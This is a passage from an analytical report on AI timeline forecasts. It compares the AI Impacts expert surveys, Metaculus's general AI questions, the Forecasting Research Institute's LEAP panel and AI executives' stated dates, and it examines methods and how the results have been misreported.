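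The 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), came between the 2016 and 2022 waves but used different wording for many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Because wording strongly affects the answers, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with the results of the other two surveys.

### How far opinion moved in 2023

The best evidence that the change is real is that it appears however one divides the answers about HLMI. The table shows the median number of years until HLMI for each of the two forms of the question. The 2022 figures are from Grace's original announcement.

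| Form of question | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents name years for given probabilities | 29 years | 17 years | 12 years |
| Respondents give probabilities for fixed years | 46 years | 34 years | 12 years |

The two question forms gave results 17 years apart in both waves, and the time remaining fell by 12 years on each form. The shift therefore doesn't depend on how AI Impacts combined them. One of those 12 years passed between the surveys, so the dates themselves moved about 11 years earlier. As Grace and colleagues point out, even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

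The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the difference. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers, including "never", for respondents who had named a year for a 50% probability. The trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years, and by 37.5 years for full automation of labor (FAOL). Neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

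The dates for narrow tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both waves, from transcribing speech to folding laundry. The median date became earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. This seems a serious objection to the idea that researchers had decided AI was progressing faster, since one might then expect them to bring forward the dates for particular abilities too.

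But most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier, and a proportional comparison is fairer. The forecast wait for HLMI fell by a little over a third. The same proportional drop would bring forward the date of a task five years away in 2022 by less than a year, and the date of a task ten years away by two to three years. The average shift of one year is at the low end of what one would expect, but it does not contradict the HLMI result.

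The pattern among the tasks also suggests that respondents were reacting to something specific, possibly the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two waves. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, the trimmed mean fell by six years for writing a bestselling novel or story and by five for answering questions that have no agreed answer. It hardly changed for playing StarCraft, Atari games or Angry Birds. Seven of the 32 tasks showed a statistically significant change, all towards earlier dates, when chance alone would produce one or two. One of the seven, a robot outrunning the fastest people in a five-kilometer race, does not fit the pattern.

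The forecast for mathematics is harder to explain. In 2023, the median for AI that routinely proves theorems worth publishing in top journals was 22 years away, nearly as far off as HLMI. That forecast could have moved much earlier, but its trimmed mean stayed almost exactly where it had been in 2022, with a confidence interval of about seven years in either direction. Respondents apparently came to expect machines that could do everything much sooner, but did not change when they expected machines to do research mathematics. This may be partly noise, because different people answered the two questions and relatively few answered about any one task. Still, it suggests that respondents did not work out the HLMI date by thinking through the abilities it would require.

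Researchers in 2023 were more optimistic about the speed of AI than those in 2022, but on most of the specific questions they were not more optimistic than those in 2016. For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, respondents in the later waves gave later dates. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers. The share of respondents who thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

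The 2023 shift can also be stated as a change in probability, which most readers would find much less dramatic. In 2022, the average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. In 2023, it reached 50% by 2047 and, by Adamczewski's reading, 80% by 2110. A straight line between those two points would give 56% by 2060, but the curve climbs more steeply at first, so the chance by 2060 must have been higher, probably about 60%. The 13-year shift therefore corresponds to a rise of roughly ten percentage points in the chance of HLMI by 2060.

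### Old answers as new findings

The preprint came out in January 2024, and VentureBeat covered the results that year, three years before the survey's 2027 date for a 10% chance. PYMNTS covered them when the journal version appeared in October 2025.

The estimate moved by 13 years over 14 months, and the change ended two years before the PYMNTS article. The article reports the change as "compared to 2022" but doesn't say when the researchers answered. A reader in the autumn of 2025 would naturally assume that opinion had changed over three years and that the respondents had seen the AI systems of 2024 and 2025. The 10% chance by 2027 also seems more urgent in the article than it did to the respondents, for whom that year was about twice as far away.

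The delay matters because other forecasts changed in the meantime. Grace and colleagues note in the journal version that the Metaculus median dropped from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The Metaculus question is different from the survey's, so the drop doesn't show what AI researchers would have answered in 2025, but it is a good reason not to assume their views had stayed the same.

PYMNTS also exaggerated the change with the subheading "Human-Level AI May Arrive Decades Earlier Than Expected". The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labor had moved by more than four decades, but the article gives only the new date, 2116. It presents the gap between 2047 and 2116 as a lag between technical feasibility and "societal transformation", though neither survey question was about adoption. The abstract of the paper's journal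 version makes the age of the data clear by opening with "In October 2023".

On 30 July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that AI Impacts' "2024 survey results should be out soon", in reply to a forum question titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The group does not appear to have published them yet, so 2047 is still the latest median from the series, and the answers behind it are more than three years old.

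Extrapolating from the last change is no substitute for a new survey. If the median forecast had kept moving 13 years earlier every 14 months, it would have reached 2034 in December 2024 and 2021, a year already past, in February 2026.

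## Metaculus forecasts of around 2030

The survey date of 2047 has not changed since October 2023. The Metaculus date of about 2030 can change from week to week because users can revise their forecasts at any time. The latest median for the site's question on general AI, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, is 15 April 2030, as of November or early December 2026.

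The Metaculus forecast of around 2030 is for a system that passes four specific tests. Metaculus has a second question with four easier tests, and the dates for the two are easy to confuse.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, users compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and for tournament prizes, and many take part for fun. Unlike traders on a prediction market, they don't stake money.

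For date questions, each user draws a probability curve with sliders. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It combines the rest into a "community prediction" that gives newer forecasts more weight. The headline date is the median of that prediction.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and weights number *n* in proportion to *e*^√*n*. If 1,900 people had active forecasts, the newest 100 would carry about 70% of the weight. The general AI question lists about 1,900 forecasters, but far fewer people determine its date at any one time.

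Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that users have left untouched for too long, by default 10% of a question's lifetime. The general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is almost 18 years. A forecast made today and never updated could still count toward the community prediction in the 2040s, though with a tiny weight.

The site has a good record on nearer events. In a yearly forecasting contest, its community prediction did better than 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. It is again unclear whether such skill carries over to distant events such as AGI, and 80,000 Hours adds that the people who answer this question seem unusually interested in AI. They are not necessarily experts in it. In *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, a reader objects to an article that used Metaculus to support a claim about what "experts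 think", and one of the article's writers concedes the point.

### Two sets of four tests

Each question describes a single system that can pass all four of its tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average across exam questions in many subjects |
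| Problem solving | A 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level coding problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind that no longer runs. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that the contest's silver prize required a program so convincing that judges would mistake the human for the machine. In an adversarial Turing test, judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favor the human.

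A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The jug would not go in the cupboard because it was too tall", followed by a question about what the pronoun refers to. The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, and the coding problems come from the APPS collection. The car is a one-eighth-scale Ferrari or an equivalent.

The tests for weakly general AI are all things that a typical college-educated person can easily do. Each test for general AI only has to be something that some people can do. In both cases, a single system must pass all the tests and be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. A bundle of four specialized programs would not qualify.

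Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the general AI question that includes Metaculus's rules for settling it. Any of three things can settle the question: a direct demonstration that one system meets every condition, a confident and credible statement from its developers that it could meet them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author picks. The answer is the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judgment comes later.

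Metaculus seems to have made the test easier between February 2025 and March 2026 without changing the question's title. Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every exam subject, and *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) quoted the same rule in February 2025. The rule is missing from the wording of 15 March 2026 preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

### Conditions that are still open

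In late July 2026, Metaculus gave these dates:

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

Both questions were still open at that point, although AI systems had long been able to do some of what they require.

Ånestrand compared the models of early 2025 with each of the conditions for general AI, and nobody appears to have published a newer comparison. The exam condition was nearly met, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring 88.7%. The robotics and coding conditions looked furthest from being met. The only score Ånestrand had for APPS, a coding test, was 22% for the older GPT-4. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 would score more than 50% because it had done much better than GPT-4 on another coding test.

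Later models have passed 90% on the exam questions, and today's models write far harder programs than a job interview requires. If the coding condition is still hard to meet, the test itself is probably the reason. Ånestrand found that most of the best models had no published score on either MMLU or APPS, and developers have little reason to go back to old tests. He also worried about errors in APPS; even a perfect programmer cannot score 90% on a test if more than a tenth of its stored answers are wrong.

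A two-hour Turing test is harder than it sounds, even for a system that talks fluently. *rocket's shortform* points out that an experienced judge can keep probing whatever AI is known to be bad at. To pass, a system has to reach human level in its weakest area, and by then it will probably be far beyond human level in others.

Assembling the model car is the clearest remaining obstacle. No developer appears to have shown a general system doing this, and 80,000 Hours wrote in February 2026 that robotics was still lagging.

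Current models are well able to read Winograd schemas and solve SAT problems, two of the tasks in the weaker question. But the question also limits how a system may learn. The system's training data can include fewer than ten SAT exams, which is a hard limit to meet for a model trained on much of the internet, and it has to master Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. A company might have to train a model specially to settle the question, and there is little obvious reason to do so.

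If a system meets all of these conditions before anyone checks, Metaculus can later use the date when the system became public, so the late check doesn't change the answer. A single unmet condition, however, does delay the date. If AI could do every desk job by 2028 and almost everyone agreed that AGI existed, but no robot built the model car until 2031, the answer would be 2031.

An obsolete test doesn't have to keep a question open forever. Under Metaculus's policy, administrators will try to replace a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent, or may annul the question, which means closing it without an answer. The Loebner condition requires only a test "of the type" that would win, so it can still be met even though the contest has ended. Forecasters have to guess how strictly administrators will read such phrases, which may explain part of the spread in their dates.

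### What a system could pass and still be unable to do

80,000 Hours considers the general AI definition too strict because it includes a robotic assembly test, and AI might do most remote work, or speed up science, without being able to assemble anything. It also considers the definition too loose because none of the four tests involves pursuing a goal over weeks or having a new scientific idea.

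The longest of the four tests lasts two hours. Exam questions and interview problems are already defined and have known answers, whereas an office worker has to notice what needs doing, remember what a client said last month and recover from mistakes. A system could pass all four tests and still be a poor employee. General AI is therefore a very different milestone from the survey's HLMI, which covers "every task", and the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 partly reflects that difference as well as disagreement between Metaculus users and AI researchers.

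Metaculus users don't seem to expect jobs to vanish at once either. In late July 2026, their median forecast was that 39.7% of the US population would be employed five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. Only 28 people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 17.7% to 55.6%. Employment also depends on whether employers adopt AI, so the forecast is weak evidence about what the technology could do.

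Another forecast is harder to reconcile with the main two. Metaculus asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median in July was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, meaning a machine that can pass exams and build a model car.

Medians from separate questions don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the one about superintelligence, but the mismatch dates back to at least March 2023. That month, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a gap of about eight years between the two main questions. A commenter, Christopher King, pointed out that the forecast wait for superintelligence was only 42.6 months. When another commenter replied that the criteria differed, King answered that they still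 implied a wait at least as long as the gap. Either the forecasters on the different questions hold different views, or some of them are not working from the written conditions.

### "Human-like AI by 2026"

In 2023 the technology news site The Decoder ran a story headlined *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. (The story is undated, but the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 18 July 2023.) The date in the headline was the median forecast for weakly general AI, then January 2026. The story gave the median for general AI, October 2031, further down.

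The story used the term "weak human-like AI" in its first sentence, but the headline omitted this qualification and presented a 50% chance as a prediction. A reader who saw only the headline would have been wrong by nearly six years about the forecast for the question that Metaculus itself calls general AI.

More seriously, the story misread the definition of weakly general AI. The Decoder described it as a system that can do everything a typical college graduate finds easy, but the system only has to perform four tasks that such a graduate finds easy. A system that fitted The Decoder's description would deserve to be called human-like, while one that can do SAT mathematics and play an old Atari game might not. The Decoder also described the robotics test for general AI as assembling "a car", without mentioning that it is a model.

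According to the summary box in an older copy of the story, the 2026 date was about 25 years earlier than the previous year's forecast. In the text below the box, the previous year's forecast is October 2042, a difference of 17 years. The 25-year change was from early 2020, when only about 20 people had made forecasts.

Weakly general AI, as Metaculus defines it, had not arrived by the median forecast date of January 2026. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since it gave even odds of a later date. Between mid-2023 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 20 months later, while the median for general AI moved 11 months earlier. AI improved enormously in those three years, so the most likely reason the easier milestone moved later is that forecasters saw how slow people were to attempt its unusual requirements.

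### The general AI median since 2020

The median forecast for general AI has moved about 40 years earlier since the question opened, but most of that shift had happened by mid-2023.

| Date of forecast | Median year for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| Mid-2022 | Mid-2057 |
| March 2023 | About 2033 |
| Mid-2023 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
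| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Late July 2026 | November 2030 |
| November or early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The first figure is 80,000 Hours' "50 years away", and the second is The Decoder's figure for a year before its story. Grace and colleagues give 2039 as the 2023 forecast. That forecast presumably dates from the start of the year, since Leong was already reporting about ten years in March.

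The median was also April 2030 in February 2025, but between those two dates it moved about three years later and then back. 80,000 Hours updated its text in February 2026 to say that forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. Its summary table still gives the January 2025 figure, 2027, though both figures were accurate when Metaculus published them.

Metaculus used to define "an artificial general intelligence" by the four tests that it now calls weakly general, so older accounts of its AGI forecasts may refer to the weaker question. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported in April 2022 that the date for the first AGI had dropped to 2036. This was almost certainly the weaker question, because a six-year drop to 2036 starts from 2042, which is The Decoder's earlier figure for weakly general AI. The figure for general AI was about 2057. Ryan Carey warned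 in a reply that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and would not be enough to automate all human work.

Gabe M, a commenter on Leong's 2023 post, fitted a straight line to the general AI forecasts and found that the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. If that trend continued, the predicted date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. In the data since the start of 2022, the predicted date moved 16 years earlier per year, which put AGI on 31 October 2023.

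### New evidence and new forecasters

A median can fall because forecasters learned something, because different people are forecasting, or because the same people now interpret the question's conditions differently. Metaculus's published medians don't show which of these caused the change.

The drop in April 2022 is hard to interpret. Leong attributed it to four recent AI papers. Basil Halperin, an economist, asked in reply whether earlier forecasters had changed their minds or people with shorter timelines had joined, and noted that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Metaculus's current weighting would give the newest 70 of 354 forecasts almost 90% of the total weight, so 70 newcomers could have moved the date without anyone else changing their mind. But an existing forecaster's update is also weighted as a new forecast, so the growth in numbers doesn't show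 which group caused the drop. The same papers may have both attracted newcomers and persuaded existing forecasters.

The timing of the turn is also puzzling. The writer Gwern Branwen observed that the median on the general AI question moved later throughout 2021, despite plenty of research that year suggesting that larger models would keep improving. It began to move earlier around the end of December, when, by Branwen's account, nothing decisive had happened. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month.

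A tournament from the same year provides better evidence that the choice of forecasters matters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters, people with top records in such tournaments, and 2046 among participating experts.

Much of the rise between February 2025 and February 2026 could be the effect of time passing, though it looks like a loss of confidence in AI. The February 2025 curve gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly over the 20 months, about 15 points of it fell before February 2026. A forecaster who learned only that general AI hadn't arrived in those 12 months would remove the 15 points. The new median would be the point where the old curve reached 57.5%. The old curve climbed from 50% in April 2030 to 75% in April 2038, so the median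 would move later by up to two and a half years, to 2032.

In June 2025, Metaculus also announced changes to how it automatically withdraws forecasts. These changes probably had little effect on this question, because its default withdrawal period is now almost 18 years.

The forecast date has moved more than two years earlier since March 2026. This needs another explanation, because time passing without a result can only push a forecast later. The number of forecasters rose from about 1,800 to about 1,900 over those months, and 100 newcomers are enough to affect the forecast under the weighting. Forecasters may also have changed how they read the conditions. Dropping the minimum score for each exam subject should have brought the date forward, though probably not by much, because the model car still had to be built.

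Progress in AI is the obvious explanation for the shift in the Metaculus date, but some forecasters may be reacting to it indirectly, through other people's forecasts. The question's page lists factors likely to bring general AI sooner, including the November 2026 update in which Lifland and colleagues forecast the automation of AI research in 2027. To the extent that Metaculus users changed their forecasts because of that update, their date is not an independent check on it.

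## The expert panel median of 2050

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI, and their median year was 2050. The institute picks these experts and pays them to keep answering questions. By contrast, anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find.

The panelists forecast the year of a vote, assuming that the vote has a particular outcome before 2100. Without that assumption, their answers give a median in the late 2050s.

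### Who sits on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, asking experts five or six questions roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and it drew up lists in four fields. The computer science list covers highly cited AI researchers and people with top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists include people who study AI and technology. The industry list covers contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies, and the policy list covers researchers at places such as RAND and Brookings. Invitees could also recommend other people, which led to 172 more invitations.

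By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

LEAP's experts therefore differ from ESPAI's, who were all AI researchers. Fewer than a quarter are computer scientists, and the institute gives each of the four fields equal weight in its results. So far this seems to have mattered little, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the fields in the first three surveys, and few were statistically significant. However, none of those surveys asked for an AGI date.

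Of roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 took part, or about 7%. That is half ESPAI's response rate, but LEAP takes much more work. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters get $1,000, and both can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

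The people who accepted differed from those invited. Some 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by giving respondents with ties to effective altruism less weight and company employees more, and the results hardly change. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the company employees who declined expect faster progress than those who accepted, giving more weight to those who accepted won't remove that bias.

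### The definition of AGI

The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
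- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

An AI lawyer would have to beat a 90th-percentile human lawyer at nine tenths of a lawyer's desk work, and could fail at the rest. But the system must meet this standard in every occupation covered, so one that met it for lawyers, accountants and programmers but not for psychotherapists would not count. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count either, however capable it was.

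The definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it leaves out physical work, allows some failures within each job, and lets the machine cost more than the worker. It is harder in one way, because its standard is a very good professional, while HLMI refers only to human workers. It also has nothing like the model-car requirement that may delay resolution of the Metaculus question on general AI.

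A footnote in the institute's summary of the results defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI product does better than the best human at "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks at work. The best human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of all tasks could leave out whole occupations, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. A system might therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

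Panelists probably used the longer definition, since the summary explicitly ties the 80% and 2050 figures to it. The footnote may be a loose paraphrase or a leftover from a draft. The exact wording is in the question details, which the institute publishes separately on the LEAP website.

The institute's earlier post on the fifth wave also left out caveats from the full report. The median superforecaster in that wave expected AI to beat a benchmark of superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, and the post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on the subject. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the omission. The human score to beat dates from 2024, many of the questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sports, and AI systems get a new attempt every two weeks. Some superforecasters gave an early date because they thought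 the benchmark would be easy to beat. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in playing down their replacement, but its objection is right.

### Forecasting what the panel will think

Respondents to the AGI question estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which that will happen if it does. They were not asked when a system will meet the definition.

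Asking about a vote makes sense because nobody is going to test an AI system against strong professionals in every desk job. Somebody has to judge whether it would pass, and a panel of experts is a reasonable choice. But the vote could come years after AGI arrives if the panel takes time to be convinced, or years before if a majority is impressed enough to say yes too early. A late vote seems more likely for a definition that covers every occupation. If so, the panelists' dates for AGI itself would be earlier than their dates for the vote.

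The same applies to the median expert's estimate of an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by then, and that the panel would have an eight-in-nine chance of recognizing it in time if it does, should also answer 80%. The remaining 20% may include doubts about the panel, which would have to last many times longer than the three years planned.

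The institute has confused a forecast of panelists' opinions with a forecast of events before. In its first wave, it described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can write a prizewinning novel and finish years of research in months or less, and no freelance programmer can outperform it. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the original version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely mirroring the rapid scenario.

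A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the mistake. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how much it could matter. For example, a panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance. She might also think the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

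That is still a probability, and the institute had asked for a share of the votes. Suppose the same panelist, who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is again 36%, but the more likely outcome is 20%. The best answer depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP's scoring rule favors the average, so she should answer 36%, even though that is higher than the chance she gives rapid progress.

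Few people will have done this arithmetic in the middle of a survey, especially since the question and its scenarios filled more than three pages. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading it. If most people made the same mistake and gave their own probability, the original sentence in the report may have been roughly true by accident. Nobody can tell from the answers how many did, so titotal thinks this result should now always carry a caveat.

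Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The question had no option for less progress. A panelist who expected AI to stand still would have had to predict votes for "slow" as the nearest match. Even when the 28% is worded correctly, then, it is not a forecast that the slow scenario will come true.

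The institute corrected the report after the criticism and now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question. They argued that the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, but can't score an opinion about which scenario came to pass. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

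titotal accepts both points. But only a handful of the 18 questions in the report were about AI progress as a whole, and those are the ones that readers remember. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* told readers that most experts in the study disagreed that AI would reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. The institute had not asked about superintelligence. The nearest thing in the first three waves was the rapid scenario, for which it had only predicted votes. Uncorrected copies of the report also remain online, including one on the ETC Journal website.

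titotal's remedy is to ask panelists for their own probability first, and for a forecast of the vote as well. The AGI question in the eighth wave goes part of the way. It asks for a probability instead of a share, so nobody has to average over possible vote counts. But it is the probability that a majority will agree, and the institute's heading for the result begins "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", without mentioning the vote.

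### A 40% chance by 2050

The same heading gives the 2050 date but omits the assumption behind it. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 gives a rough overall forecast.

| Year | Chance of agreement by then, assuming it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
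| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 row is an estimate that the institute did not publish. A chance of 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the estimate uses the halfway point between 2050 and 2065, which is the middle of 2057. The chance rises more slowly in later years, taking 11 years to go from 25% to 50% and 15 years to go from 50% to 75%, so it may reach 62.5% a year or so earlier. "The late 2050s" is about as precise as the published figures allow.

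The result depends heavily on the 80%. With the same conditional dates, a 95% chance of agreement before 2100 would give an overall median of about 2052, and a 60% chance would give one after 2065. A panelist who put the chance below 50% would have no median year this century, but could still have answered "2050" to the second part of the question.

Multiplying the two medians also gives only an approximation. Suppose three panelists give chances of 99%, 80% and 50% that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, they give chances of 90%, 30% and 50%, respectively, that it will have agreed by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives overall chances of 89%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%.

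Other combinations would make the product too low. The product is exact when the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person is then the median on both. The two orders are probably similar, since people who think AGI is likely tend to expect it sooner, but we would need the individual answers to know how similar.

The years 2039 and 2065 are each the median of many experts' answers, so the range between them describes how unsure a typical expert is. It leaves out how much experts disagree with one another, and so does not cover half of expert opinion. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading such a range as a confidence interval. In their example, the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's range was 9% to 28%, but when they pooled the experts' whole probability curves, the middle half of the result ran from 7.3%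 to 34.6%. Across all the questions that allowed this comparison, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation. A pooled forecast for AGI would therefore probably reach 25% before 2039 and 75% after 2065.

### Two medians of 2047

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median year was 2047. Grace and colleagues got the same year for HLMI when they surveyed AI researchers for ESPAI in October 2023.

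The match is a coincidence. At most a few dozen people with strong forecasting records gave the first date, in the spring of 2026, for a majority vote about desk work. More than 1,700 researchers gave the second, two and a half years earlier, for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The LEAP date also assumes that the vote succeeds this century. By the same multiplication as before, the superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is about 40%, whereas the researchers' 50% already allows for the possibility that HLMI never arrives. (ESPAI had an assumption of its own, that nothing seriously disrupts science.)

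LEAP's milestone is easier in most respects, so forecasters who shared the researchers' views should have given an earlier year for it. The superforecasters did not, which suggests they were, if anything, slightly more cautious about the technology, unless they were allowing many years for the panel to decide. The two forecasts therefore don't independently confirm 2047.

### Changes that LEAP can measure

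Unlike ESPAI, LEAP can ask the same people a question again, and it did so for the first time in its eighth wave. The repeated question asked about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% among six levels, from 5 to 10, of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture.

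A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability they gave each one. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A rise of 0.2 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

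The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The average rise is therefore what remained after large changes in both directions mostly canceled out. The institute's summary gives no margin of error for that rise.

Dropouts could make the shift unrepresentative, although newcomers can't explain it as they might in ESPAI. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by a further 4% before the third. Those still answering after nine months may be the ones most interested in AI. Panelists can also compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute publishes results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about AI.

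The institute considers the impact question inherently subjective and will never score it, so LEAP can show how the answers change over time but not whose forecasts were accurate. It can show both for many of its other questions, such as how well AI will do on a set of hard mathematics problems by 2030. LEAP plans to repeat many of these other questions from the second year onward.

The AGI question was new in the eighth wave, so LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050. The institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports updated forecasts of AI's impact, not the date of AGI. A panelist who sees companies adopting existing AI faster than expected might raise the impact forecast without changing the AGI date. A second round of answers from the same people is needed to show whether their views on that date are changing.

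## Company executives' claims of AGI by 2027

The LEAP experts gave their median of 2050 in spring 2026. That September, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters he thought AGI had arrived. Other executives had already named years such as 2026, 2027 and 2030. News reports often summarize these executives' statements as a claim that company leaders expect AGI by 2027, but only some of the statements point to that year, and several don't mention AGI.

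Unlike survey respondents, who answer the same question, executives choose their own milestones and wording, and they often speak while launching a product or arguing for a policy. The table sorts statements from Brockman and four chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

| Type of claim | Speaker and date | Milestone | Year | Hedge |
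|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2032 | "Possible"; may take longer |
| Earliest plausible date | Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | 2026 | Could take much longer |
| Earliest plausible date | Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | 2027 to 2028 | Could be considerably further off |
| Most likely date | Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | 2025 | "Probably" |
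| Most likely date | Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 to 2027 | "Most likely" |
| Most likely date | Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | A wide range |
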